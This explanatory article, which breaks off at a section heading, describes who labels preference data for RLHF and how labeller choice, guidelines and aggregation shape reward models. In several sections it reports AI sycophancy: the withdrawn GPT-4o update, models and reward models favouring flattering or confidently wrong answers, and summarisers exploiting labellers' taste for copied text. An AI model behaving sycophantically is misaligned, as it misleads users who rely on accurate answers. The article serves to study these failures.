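# Who labels the data used to align language models: researchers, prompt writers, contracted labellers and the public

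## What is a preference label, and which decisions stand behind it?

A developer first trains a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict what comes next, which makes it better at continuing a passage than at answering a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

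Part of that further training rests on people's opinions. A developer shows someone a prompt (a question or instruction for the model) and two possible answers, and asks which is better. The recorded choice is a preference label, and the person who makes it, paid or unpaid, is a labeller. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many thousands of these labels to change the model's behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) then established it for neural networks through experiments on simulated robots and Atari games.

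Comparisons are the standard form of feedback, though ratings, corrections and written comments are also used. Comparisons let people judge qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. For example, most people can say which of two letters of condolence they would rather receive, even though nobody can give a formula for a good one. Christiano's group also found that, in some settings, people gave comparisons more easily than absolute scores.

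### From one choice to a changed model

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that his sister has not spoken to him since he missed their father's seventieth birthday, and asks whether he should apologise first. The model produces two answers. Answer A tells him to ring her this week, apologise without excuses and leave the old grievances for another day. Answer B tells him that his own hurt matters too, and suggests waiting until she is ready to hear his side. A labeller reads both and picks A. The developer then adds a row to its database containing the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

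As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen. Both may be right or both wrong, so that row doesn't prove that A is good advice. The labeller's reasons are usually missing too. She may have chosen A for its advice, its tone or its shorter length.

The developer then trains a reward model by taking a language model, replacing the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, and adjusting it until the answers that labellers chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors did the labelling, and the reward model's training data covered some 33,000 prompts. To save time, each labeller ranked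 between four and nine answers at once, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

The language model then writes answers to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to favour answers that score well. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, the language model can learn to write answers that score highly without being good, so a penalty limits how far it moves from its starting point. In the InstructGPT project, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. A contractor's choice about the missed birthday therefore has a small influence on answers to questions that no labeller ever saw.

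Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had 175 billion. These labellers were again hired contractors, although some had supplied none of the training data.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside training on written examples and training on problems whose answers a program can check. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which still needs preference labels but trains the language model on them directly.

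### What the score measures

To fit a reward model, a developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(a labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the score gap, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Only the gap affects the prediction, so scores of 7 and 6 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. The InstructGPT team therefore had to choose a zero point themselves, and they shifted all the scores so that answers written by their own labellers averaged zero.

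Suppose that 100 labellers judge the two answers about the sister, and 73 prefer A. Fitting means finding the gap that makes those votes most probable. In practice, the developer minimises the average penalty per vote, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that vote. With a gap of 0, the average is 0.69. With a gap of 3, the model gives A far too high a probability, so the 27 votes for B incur large penalties and the average rises to 0.86. The average is lowest, at 0.58, when the formula gives A a probability of exactly 73 per cent. This happens when the gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.0.

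If a different hundred people compared the same two answers, and 40 preferred A and 60 preferred B, the fitted gap would be the logarithm of 40/60, about −0.4. The language model would now shift towards telling the man to wait. The score therefore depends on whom the developer asked as well as on the answers.

What happens to the 27 who preferred B? Under the formula each answer has one underlying strength, and votes are a noisy reflection of it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, make the same point about RLHF in general: its methods assume a single true reward function behind everyone's preferences, give or take some noise. A labeller who disagrees on principle therefore looks just like one who clicked the wrong button. And disagreement is common. InstructGPT's labellers chose the same answer as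 one another only about 73 per cent of the time. (This is a figure about pairs of labellers, so it is not the same thing as a 73-to-27 split. Two people drawn at random from a pool that splits 73 to 27 would agree only 61 per cent of the time.)

Christiano's group separately allowed for slips by assuming a 10 per cent chance that a labeller answers at random, however obvious the choice. On that assumption, the 73 votes give a gap of about 1.1 instead of 1.0. This small difference comes entirely from a researcher's guess about human error.

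The formula also leaves out how strongly people feel. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, imagine a population rating two policies, one on abortion and one on traffic. Both could get 60 per cent approval on a yes-or-no question, while a finer scale would show ratings near the extremes for abortion and near the middle for traffic. Many developers collect finer judgments, on scales from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert notes that they often reduce these to a binary choice before training the reward model.

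Collecting a hundred votes on one comparison is expensive, so a single contractor labelled most of the InstructGPT comparisons. Fitted to one vote for A alone, the gap between the two answers' scores would grow without limit, because widening it always makes that vote more probable. The gap stays limited because one network has to score every answer in the dataset, and other labellers have judged similar comparisons differently. The "pool" behind a score is therefore made up of individuals who each saw different prompts.

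### Five roles behind one label

The labeller's click is the visible part. Around it sit other decisions, which may belong to one person or to five different parties.

The prompt writer decides what to include. The brother chose to mention the birthday and may have left out what he said to his sister the week before, and every later judgment depends on his version. Together, prompt writers also determine which subjects come up. For InstructGPT, most of them were OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which tilted the group towards people in the employees' networks. The contractors also wrote some prompts, because the earliest models had to be trained on instructions and customers seldom sent any.

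A model usually writes the answers, but a developer decides which model to use and how many answers to draw from it. If both answers urge the brother to make peace, no labeller can choose one that advises him to keep his distance.

Labellers decide which answer is "better" by following written instructions called labelling guidelines. These might cover whether a good answer to a man in a dispute with his sister should take his side, weigh her interests too, or decline to advise without hearing more. OpenAI's researchers wrote the InstructGPT guidelines and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues say the model was aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers'. The finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer, and they suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward humility about what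 one knows. They also told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same pair of answers could correctly get opposite labels at the two stages.

A labeller's own background can also affect the judgement. One who grew up in a family where the younger sibling always apologises may find answer A obvious, while another may find it humiliating, and neither knows the brother. InstructGPT's labellers had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the customer may have meant something else.

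Last, somebody decides how to combine the judgments, even if only by default. Suppose the developer pools the two groups of a hundred from the example above. That gives A 113 of the 200 votes and a gap of about 0.26, a weak preference for apologising that describes neither group. Conitzer and colleagues call this kind of pooling an implicit and rather opaque form of preference aggregation. A developer who wants a different rule, such as giving some labellers' votes more weight, has to choose it.

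One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. When a chat application asks a user which of two answers to their question they prefer, the user is both prompt writer and judge, and the company fills the other three roles. A researcher working alone can fill all five, except that a model drafts the answers.

### Two meanings of "authors as annotators"

Machine-learning papers often call labellers annotators, and the phrase "authors as annotators" can then mean two quite different things.

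An author-annotator is a researcher who labels data or gives feedback for their own study. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 95 papers on human feedback and looked most closely at the 50 that used it to steer large language models. In at least 13 of these, authors did some of the work themselves. Besides labelling, this included writing example prompts or principles for a model to follow, and evaluating the results. In a clear example, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether a model can improve its summaries after reading written criticism. Two of its authors wrote the criticism, and two others, who had not taken part in that, judged the revised summaries.

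It can also mean that a *prompt's* author judges the answers to it, as the brother would if the chatbot let him choose between A and B. He would be a prompt writer who also labels, and he doesn't need to know anything about machine learning. The worry with an author-annotator is that they know what the researchers hope to find. The brother knows better than anyone what he meant, but he may prefer the answer that flatters him. Both worries apply when a researcher types a question into her own model and rates the replies.

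### Closed and open collection

Outsiders often cannot find out who filled which role. Preference collection is closed when only the developer and its data vendors (the companies that recruit and manage labellers) know the labels, the labellers and the guidelines, and it becomes more open as the developer publishes more of this information. Ouyang and colleagues published their guidelines and described their workforce, which is more than most do. Kirk and colleagues found solid documentation of the people who gave the feedback in only nine of the 50 papers they reviewed closely. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose makers have released fully open human preference data together with their collection methods.

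Some of the labels may come from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human judge and usually applies written principles. Today's leading developers have not made public how they divide the work between models and human labellers.

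## What happened when researchers labelled their own training data?

In the 2017 experiments that brought preference learning to neural networks, contractors gave most of the labels. They watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A choice usually took three to five seconds. Christiano and colleagues gave them only a sentence or two about each task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, contractors were told to prefer the clip in which its centre moved further right, and to break ties by height. Those who judged an Atari game had to play it for five minutes first.

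All 15 of these benchmark tasks came with a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the learning system and used afterwards to check how well the system had done. For two of the robotics tasks, an author did the labelling "due to time constraints". These were Reacher, an arm that should stay close to a red dot, and Cheetah, a robot that should run to the right as fast as it can. It mattered less who gave the labels because the hidden score was used to measure the results, so an author who wanted the method to work could not inflate them.

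On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as labels computed from the score to equally efficient. They did better than the computed labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the researchers had asked labellers to prefer clips in which it stood upright. So the researchers' idea of good behaviour influenced the robot's training even when contractors did the labelling.

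### Three behaviours without a score

The researchers then tried behaviours that no benchmark scored, and here they gave all the feedback themselves. Hopper learned to do one backflip after another from 900 choices, made in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 choices, also in under an hour. In the driving game Enduro, a car learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300. (The instructions for contractors also include a version of the driving task, so contractors may have worked on it at some point.)

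Christiano and colleagues do not say why they took over the labelling, but it was probably because the person who thought of the backflip can recognise a good one immediately. A contractor would need to know whether half a rotation with a bad landing beats a tidy hop. The awkward cases also change as the robot improves, and an author can adjust to them without rewriting any instructions.

The drawback is that the same people chose the goal, gave the labels and decided that the robot had succeeded. The researchers published videos, which are a decent check for a backflip because anyone can see whether the robot goes over and lands on its feet.

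The videos don't show how much effort the training took. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that non-experts could use, and they reported that new behaviours took "about an hour of human time". But the people who spent that hour had built the algorithm, and they may have known, for example, that rewarding small steps towards a backflip would help it learn. The paper includes no run in which a contractor taught the backflip, so it is unclear whether a contractor would have needed one hour or five.

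### Passing the authors' judgment to a vendor

Two years later, some of the same researchers applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing book passages cheerfully, continuing them with vivid physical detail, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts. For each label, a person chose the best of four texts.

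The style tasks needed only about 5,000 labels, but the researchers collected up to 60,000 for each kind of summary. They bought the labels from Scale AI, a data vendor, and explained each task with a few lines of instructions and example comparisons they had labelled themselves, about 100 in all. They acknowledge that labellers also learned from these examples, so the written instructions did not completely define the task.

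The authors' standard then reached Scale's freelancers indirectly. Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labellers and collected questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these questions into the freelancers' work as hidden tests and dropped freelancers who did badly. Scale only sometimes checked the labels against the authors' own.

The trained summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news. Labellers nonetheless preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96 per cent of the Reddit comparisons and 84 per cent of the news ones. Their instructions penalised invented facts but did not mention copying. Copied sentences are also usually true, and a labeller in a hurry can easily check that they appear in the source. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged something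 other than the quality the researchers had in mind, and that the researchers' quality control had missed this.

Throughout the project, the researchers also labelled outputs themselves, because they knew they would at least try to do it honestly. But they felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the results and left out all but one. The one they published was a count, for each dataset, of how many of 30 summaries made only claims that the source supported. The copying model's count was 26 for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on summaries written by people. Checking whether the source supports a summary's claims is a narrower task than choosing the best summary, and it leaves less room for an author's taste.

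Hiring outside labellers did not solve the problem of the same people both training and evaluating a model. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who trained it, because the model may have learned the pool's quirks. They published sample outputs so that readers could judge for themselves, as they could with the backflip videos.

The researchers also describe a night when their distance from the labellers let a coding mistake go unnoticed. The mistake reversed the reward, so the model learned to produce whatever labellers disliked most. The researchers had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt a run.

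### Managing labellers more closely

OpenAI's next paper on summarising Reddit posts was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wanted summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments", and they hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. In effect, the labellers' job was to reproduce the researchers' choices on a larger scale.

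The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They discussed disagreements with a few early hires before writing instructions for everyone else. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After training, the researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, as the InstructGPT team later did, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a labeller by video call. They also dropped the weakest performers.

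Labellers had to write down what they took each summary to mean before they read the Reddit post. People who have already read the post tend to fill in whatever a vague summary leaves out, so this rule exposed the vagueness first.

On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. The margins of error are two points for the first figure and four for the second, so the two rates could be equal. Labellers also had to agree with the researchers to keep their jobs, so the 77 per cent partly reflects which labellers the researchers chose to keep. The figure is evidence that the labels matched what the researchers wanted, but not that anyone outside the project would have wanted the same thing.

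The researchers' own labelling also helped check an earlier suspicion. Labellers in 2020 still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the summary that came with it, which looks like the copying problem again. Stiennon and colleagues went through the comparisons by hand and generally agreed with the labellers. The reference summaries for news seem to have been poor, so the earlier labellers may have been right about them. On Reddit, however, the 2019 labellers had preferred the opening sentences of a post to its human-written summary 97 per cent of the time, whereas simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labellers.

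### Comparing agreement rates

At first sight, the researchers of 2020 also agreed with each other better than those of 2019, at 73 per cent against about 60. But Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose among four texts, and the later project offered two. Two people who choose at random will agree 25 per cent of the time with four options and 50 per cent of the time with two. The usual remedy is to measure how far agreement rises above chance, as a share of how far it could rise:

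corrected agreement = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A value of 0 means agreement is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. For four options, 60 per cent agreement becomes (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. For two options, 73 per cent becomes (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50, or about 0.46, so the apparent improvement disappears.

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 paper gives conflicting figures for how often its authors agreed with labellers. The main text gives 38 per cent for cheerful continuations and 46 per cent for Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix gives those figures for agreement between two labellers, and lists agreement between an author and a labeller as 44 per cent for continuations and 38 per cent for summaries. The appendix is probably right, because the researchers explain there that they got the numbers by having two authors each label 100 questions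 that five labellers had already answered. The table below uses the appendix's figures for 2019.

| Task | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cheerful of four continuations (2019) | Two authors | 62% | 0.49 |
| | An author and a labeller | 44% | 0.25 |
| | Two labellers | 38% | 0.17 |
| Best of four Reddit summaries (2019) | Two authors | 61% | 0.48 |
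| | An author and a labeller | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two labellers | 46% | 0.28 |
| Better of two Reddit summaries (2020) | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| | A researcher and a labeller | 77% | 0.54 |

Researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, but labellers matched the researchers better in the later one. On Reddit summaries, the corrected figure rose from 0.17 to 0.54. If the main text of the 2019 paper is right, the starting figure was 0.28, and the figure still nearly doubled.

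On the 2019 summaries, two labellers agreed with each other more often than an author and a labeller did, as would be expected if labellers shared a habit that the authors lacked, such as looking for copied sentences. If labellers were simply less careful than the authors, an author and a labeller should have agreed more often than two labellers, as happened with the cheerful continuations. The evidence is thin because it rests on two authors and 100 questions, and the authors' figures have a margin of error of about five points.

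Correcting for chance also doesn't account for how hard the comparisons are. In the 2020 project, researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 per cent on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95 per cent after they discussed the comparisons, but their judgements were then no longer independent.

### How common is the practice?

By early 2023, few researchers were labelling preference data in bulk. Almost all of the 50 language-model papers that Kirk and colleagues examined used crowdworkers for training, evaluation or both. At least 13 relied on their own authors, but mostly to write prompts and principles or to evaluate rather than to label. Kirk and colleagues add that authors who do none of these things still influence feedback, because they write the guidelines.

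The clearest exception is the 2022 language-feedback project by Scheurer and colleagues, in which two authors wrote the criticism and two others did the judging, so nobody graded summaries that followed their own advice. But the judges were still co-authors with the same interest in seeing the method succeed.

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited more recent practice in language-processing research. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the field's main conferences. They found the papers by searching for words such as "annotator" and "human evaluation". The tasks include every kind of language labelling, from marking up grammar to rating machine-written text, so the audit is only indirect evidence about preference labels.

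Papers on subjective or social uses of language, such as hate speech and humour, were less likely than others to use their authors as labellers and more likely to use crowdworkers or a mixture of groups. This is sensible, since a labeller's background is most likely to affect the answer on these subjects.

Counting the tasks that authors labelled overall is harder, because papers are often vague about who did the labelling. To test their method, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had at least two people closely read each paper in a sample of 41. The readers agreed on the source of the labellers (authors, crowdworkers, another group, a mixture, or not reported) only 66 per cent of the time. The language model matched the readers' final answer 59 per cent of the time, so any count of author-labelled tasks made this way will be rough.

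The same test shows why raw agreement can mislead even when the number of options is fixed. Two readers gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time on whether a paper discussed its labellers' country of origin. Hardly any paper did, so two people who answered "no" almost every time would agree almost every time. Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for how often each answer occurs, was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the low score to the shortage of positive cases rather than to real disagreement.

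Some of the audit's readers were also its co-authors, so the audit is an example of researchers labelling their own data. The readers worked from written definitions, judged each task independently, then settled their differences and published how often they had disagreed. Most papers in the audit reported much less. Only 19 per cent of the tasks came with any account of how the labellers were trained, and only 34 per cent came with usable guidelines.

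### When is an author a good judge?

Saving money is a weak reason for researchers to label their own data. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The larger benefit is that researchers don't have to explain the task to others and wait for the labels. A researcher with a new idea can label a few hundred examples in an afternoon, discover that the question is badly worded, and start again the next day. Hiring labellers in 2020 took thousands of hours of their time and a good deal of the researchers' time. Researchers also know what they are looking for, and in 2019 they applied their criteria more consistently than the vendor's labellers did.

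However, consistency can come from shared assumptions. Two people who designed a task together tend to make the same choices, including the same mistakes. When a single author does the labelling, as on Reacher and Cheetah, there is nobody to disagree, and a personal quirk looks just like a judgment about quality. A second labeller who had no part in the design would at least reveal such quirks.

An author's knowledge of the hypothesis is more likely to bias labels used to evaluate a method than labels used to train with it. While a robot is learning its backflip, both clips come from the same robot, so the author has no rival method to mark down. When the author later compares the new method with an old one, the author's hopes can decide the result. Hiding which system produced which answer would help, as would having people outside the project make the comparison. Author labels are therefore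 easier to defend in a pilot study, or in training that ends with an independent test, than as evidence that a method works.

None of these precautions helps if researchers are the wrong people to ask. They can say what they meant by a backflip, and perhaps what makes a good summary, but they have no special knowledge of whether a man should ring the sister who stopped speaking to him. Stiennon and colleagues, whose method was to get labellers to agree with them, wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate "gold standard" where people might disagree about how a model should behave. They recommended that people from the groups a model affects should help to define good behaviour, and that developers should hire them as labellers.

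## Should the person who wrote the prompt also judge the answers?

If a man asks a model whether he should ring his sister, he is an obvious alternative to researchers as a judge of the answers, because he will have to live with the consequences. But he may prefer the flattering answer.

### One worker, both jobs

In an early project, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a chat window, a worker asked the model for help with any task it could do in text. The worker then saw two replies, sometimes from one model and sometimes from two, and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from that reply, and the worker wrote the next message. A typical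 conversation produced about four preference labels.

Workers also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest mark and treated the rest as simple choices. In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply. In total, they made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harm.

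Most of the workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They lived in the United States and held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them supplied roughly 80 per cent of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations and kept working with the people whose writing was varied and sophisticated. The group of regulars eventually numbered about 30, half of them hired through the freelancing site Upwork. When 28 of the regulars answered an anonymous survey, 23 were between 25 and 44, and 19 were white.

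Nobody in this group had to pass a labelling test. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well, and writing was easier to check than judgement.

Relying on 20 people matters more here because the same people wrote the prompts and judged the answers. If they had only labelled, someone else would have chosen the subjects. Instead, a worker who kept asking about films would have influenced both how often films came up and what the model learned to say about them.

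The Anthropic researchers also labelled about 320 of the comparisons, and agreed with the workers about 63 per cent of the time. Corrected for chance, as in the previous section, their agreement was 0.26, against 0.54 between researchers and labellers in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. OpenAI had trained its labellers to agree with its researchers, while Anthropic had mostly let workers follow their own intuitions. Some of the disagreement may also be because the Anthropic researchers were reading someone else's conversations.

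The largest reward model, trained on all the workers' labels, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers did. This fits the explanation, because an individual worker's choice may reflect a mistake or private knowledge of what the worker wanted, and both tend to average out when a model is trained on thousands of choices. But Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, so the slight difference is weak evidence.

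### Who judged what in Sparrow and Self-Instruct

DeepMind trained the chatbot Sparrow to answer factual questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) explain in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* that in the preference task, one of the raters' two jobs, a model wrote the user's lines as well as Sparrow's. The rater read an unfinished conversation, picked the best of several possible next lines, then did the same for the next speaker. The raters therefore chose questions that they hadn't written and that nobody in the conversation wanted answered.

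In the other job, the prompt writer also judged the answers. Each participant received one rule, such as a ban on financial advice, tried to steer Sparrow into breaking it, and then reported whether it had. Someone who has spent ten minutes trying to get a rule broken may be keen to report success. Raters also reviewed conversations from this task, and they agreed less on subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

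Sparrow's raters lived in the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. When choosing the best of three replies, they agreed 67 per cent of the time, or about 0.5 after correction for chance. This is higher than Anthropic's 0.26, but it doesn't show that separate judges are more consistent, because Sparrow's figure compares raters with other raters, leaves out ties and comes from people who had passed comprehension checks.

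The prompt writers in *Self-Instruct* (2022) graded answers to test models but gave no preference labels for training, although the paper is sometimes cited as another case of prompt writers giving feedback. The researchers had GPT-3 generate instructions and answers, then trained it on the results. To test the trained model, some of them wrote 252 new instructions, from drafting emails to writing programs. Two of these writers then graded the answers from every model tested on a four-point scale. These two were both researchers on the paper and prompt writers, so both meanings of "authors as annotators" apply to them.

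The researchers chose the prompt writers as graders because ordinary crowdworkers could not judge some of the tasks, such as converting statements in formal logic into plain English. As precautions, they hid the models' names, shuffled the answers, and gave the graders a target answer written along with the instruction. The two graders' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.58 on the four grades and 0.75 on whether an answer was acceptable. The published scores come from one grader, and the other grader's scores showed the same trends.

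Three years later, *REFINE-AF* (2025) reused the 252 instructions, and its researchers graded the answers themselves. This time the graders had not written the prompts, but they were still assessing their own method, which they found performed better than the original.

### Why let the writer judge?

The person who wrote a prompt knows what it was for. InstructGPT's labellers had to guess this, and the guess can decide the label. Anthropic's guidelines said that a good reply to someone in a difficult personal situation might show empathy, while someone with a practical question probably wants a short answer. A message about a sister who has stopped speaking to her brother could come from either kind of person. Some of the Upwork workers could edit a reply to match what they had wanted, and the researchers recorded the edited version as better than the original. An outsider could correct mistakes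 this way but would have to guess what else the writer wanted.

The other argument is practical. Lambert notes that collecting long conversations is "not really practical" if prompt writers aren't allowed to label replies, because somebody has to choose a reply before the writer can continue. A separate judge would have to be available at every turn.

Sparrow avoided this problem by having a model play the user. Glaese and colleagues also report that Google collected conversations for its chatbot LaMDA and had people label the transcripts separately, though with scores instead of comparisons. Separate judges can therefore label long conversations, but either a model plays the user or no one chooses between answers during the conversation.

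The argument from intention is also weaker for paid workers than for the brother. A worker who has to keep a conversation going will often invent a need. Anthropic suggested that its workers ask nonsense questions, such as why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta, and hope for an objection. A worker who types that question doesn't want to know the answer. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists as unresolved whether labels from a workplace carry over to the people who end up using the model.

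Even so, people often judge answers to their own prompts. Meta's labellers for Llama 2, participants in the PRISM research dataset and visitors to public voting sites have all done so.

### Schulman's question

Lambert's textbook reports an open question, inspired by John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on reinforcement learning there, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the answers. The concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

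People often reveal their beliefs in how they word their prompts. If they then prefer the answer that agrees with them, training on their labels can teach the model to agree with users, even on subjects where a mistake is dangerous.

In an invented example, a woman with flu is taking the full daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States). She has also started taking a cold-and-flu powder, and tells a chatbot that this must be safe because the powder is a different medicine. Reply A praises her for looking after herself and says that two remedies will cover more of her symptoms. Reply B warns her that many of these powders also contain paracetamol and that too much of it can damage the liver. It tells her to stop taking both until she has checked the ingredients, and to ring a pharmacist about what she has already taken.

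If the woman judges, she may pick A because it is reassuring and she thinks it is true. But the box is on her kitchen table, so if B prompts her to read the label before she chooses, she learns something no other judge can see.

A stranger has no pride at stake, but he may share the prompt writer's mistaken belief. He also can't see the box, so he might choose A for its warmth or B for its careful tone without knowing which is correct.

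A pharmacist would pick B immediately. She doesn't know which powder the woman bought either, but she knows how common the ingredient is and how serious the mistake could be. She may not notice that B's wording would frighten an anxious patient, but the woman could point that out.

Suppose 70 of 100 users with this belief choose A. The scoring formula from the first section then puts A ahead by the logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Adding ten pharmacists who all choose B changes the count to 70 against 40, and A still leads by 0.56. Each pharmacist's vote would have to count four times as much as a user's to produce a tie. A few experts in a large pool of users therefore make little difference unless the developer gives them more weight.

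The error can also grow within a conversation. If the woman picks A, the model continues from A, and she might next ask how many sachets she can take in a day. Later comparisons then start from a conversation built on the mistake.

### Evidence from labels and ratings

Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to be suspicious of web links, because the model had no internet access and often made them up. Yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work. The reward model also picked up a taste for confident answers. It strongly preferred a polished but subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to one that admitted ignorance and suggested a search. (The researchers had written both answers by hand, so they differed from anything in its training data.)

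These are failures of checking, and they don't show that the workers wanted flattery. A third party who didn't click on the link would have made the same mistake. After training on these labels, Anthropic's larger models did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so letting writers judge evidently didn't make the models less truthful across the board.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the worry more directly. They analysed comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, in which workers had judged replies to their own messages, and found that workers were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. But people who judged replies to misconceptions supplied by somebody else also sometimes preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a correct one. Using a different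 judge may therefore remove the wish to be agreed with, but many people would still be unable to tell which reply is right.

Those labels came from paid workers and much weaker models than today's. A similar problem appeared with ordinary users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made it too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests with users had looked good before the release, but some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

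This is the best-known case of a developer linking its own users' ratings to flattery, but several things changed at once, so it can't show how much the ratings contributed. A thumbs-up also differs from a comparison. If the app had shown the woman with flu only reply A, she could have approved it without seeing the warning in B.

### Comparing writers with outsiders

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would have prompt writers and outsiders choose between the same pairs of replies. Only some of the prompts would reveal a mistaken belief. If writers favoured the agreeable reply more than outsiders did, but only when it agreed with something they believed, Schulman's worry would be justified. Adding a second group of outsiders would show how much two people disagree when neither wrote the prompt.

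Lambert still treats the question as open. In the closest published attempt to address it, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had workers review one another's conversations and rate each comparison, but their aim was to find out who was doing good work. They gave up on using agreement between writers and reviewers as a guide to quality because replies were harder to choose between in more sophisticated conversations, so workers who raised difficult subjects got lower agreement scores. Changes to the models during the project made the scores even harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues give no figures for how often writers and reviewers agreed, and they don't report whether writers favoured replies that matched their own views.

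They also considered using people's performance as reviewers to predict how well they would write conversations, but their reviewing performance matched the researchers' own spot checks poorly. Someone can apparently be good at one job and not the other, which is some evidence against Anthropic's guess that good writers make good judges.

*Self-Instruct* would suit a small version of the test, because each grader judged all 252 instructions, presumably including some that the other had written. Comparing the two graders' marks on the instructions each had written would show whether writers grade answers to their own prompts differently. It would be a weak test of flattery, though, because few people have strong feelings about an instruction to write a program.

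A developer may have run the full experiment privately. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found limited information about how developers select and train labellers. Recent documents disclose less about human feedback than the early papers did.

### Delays, second judges and better instructions

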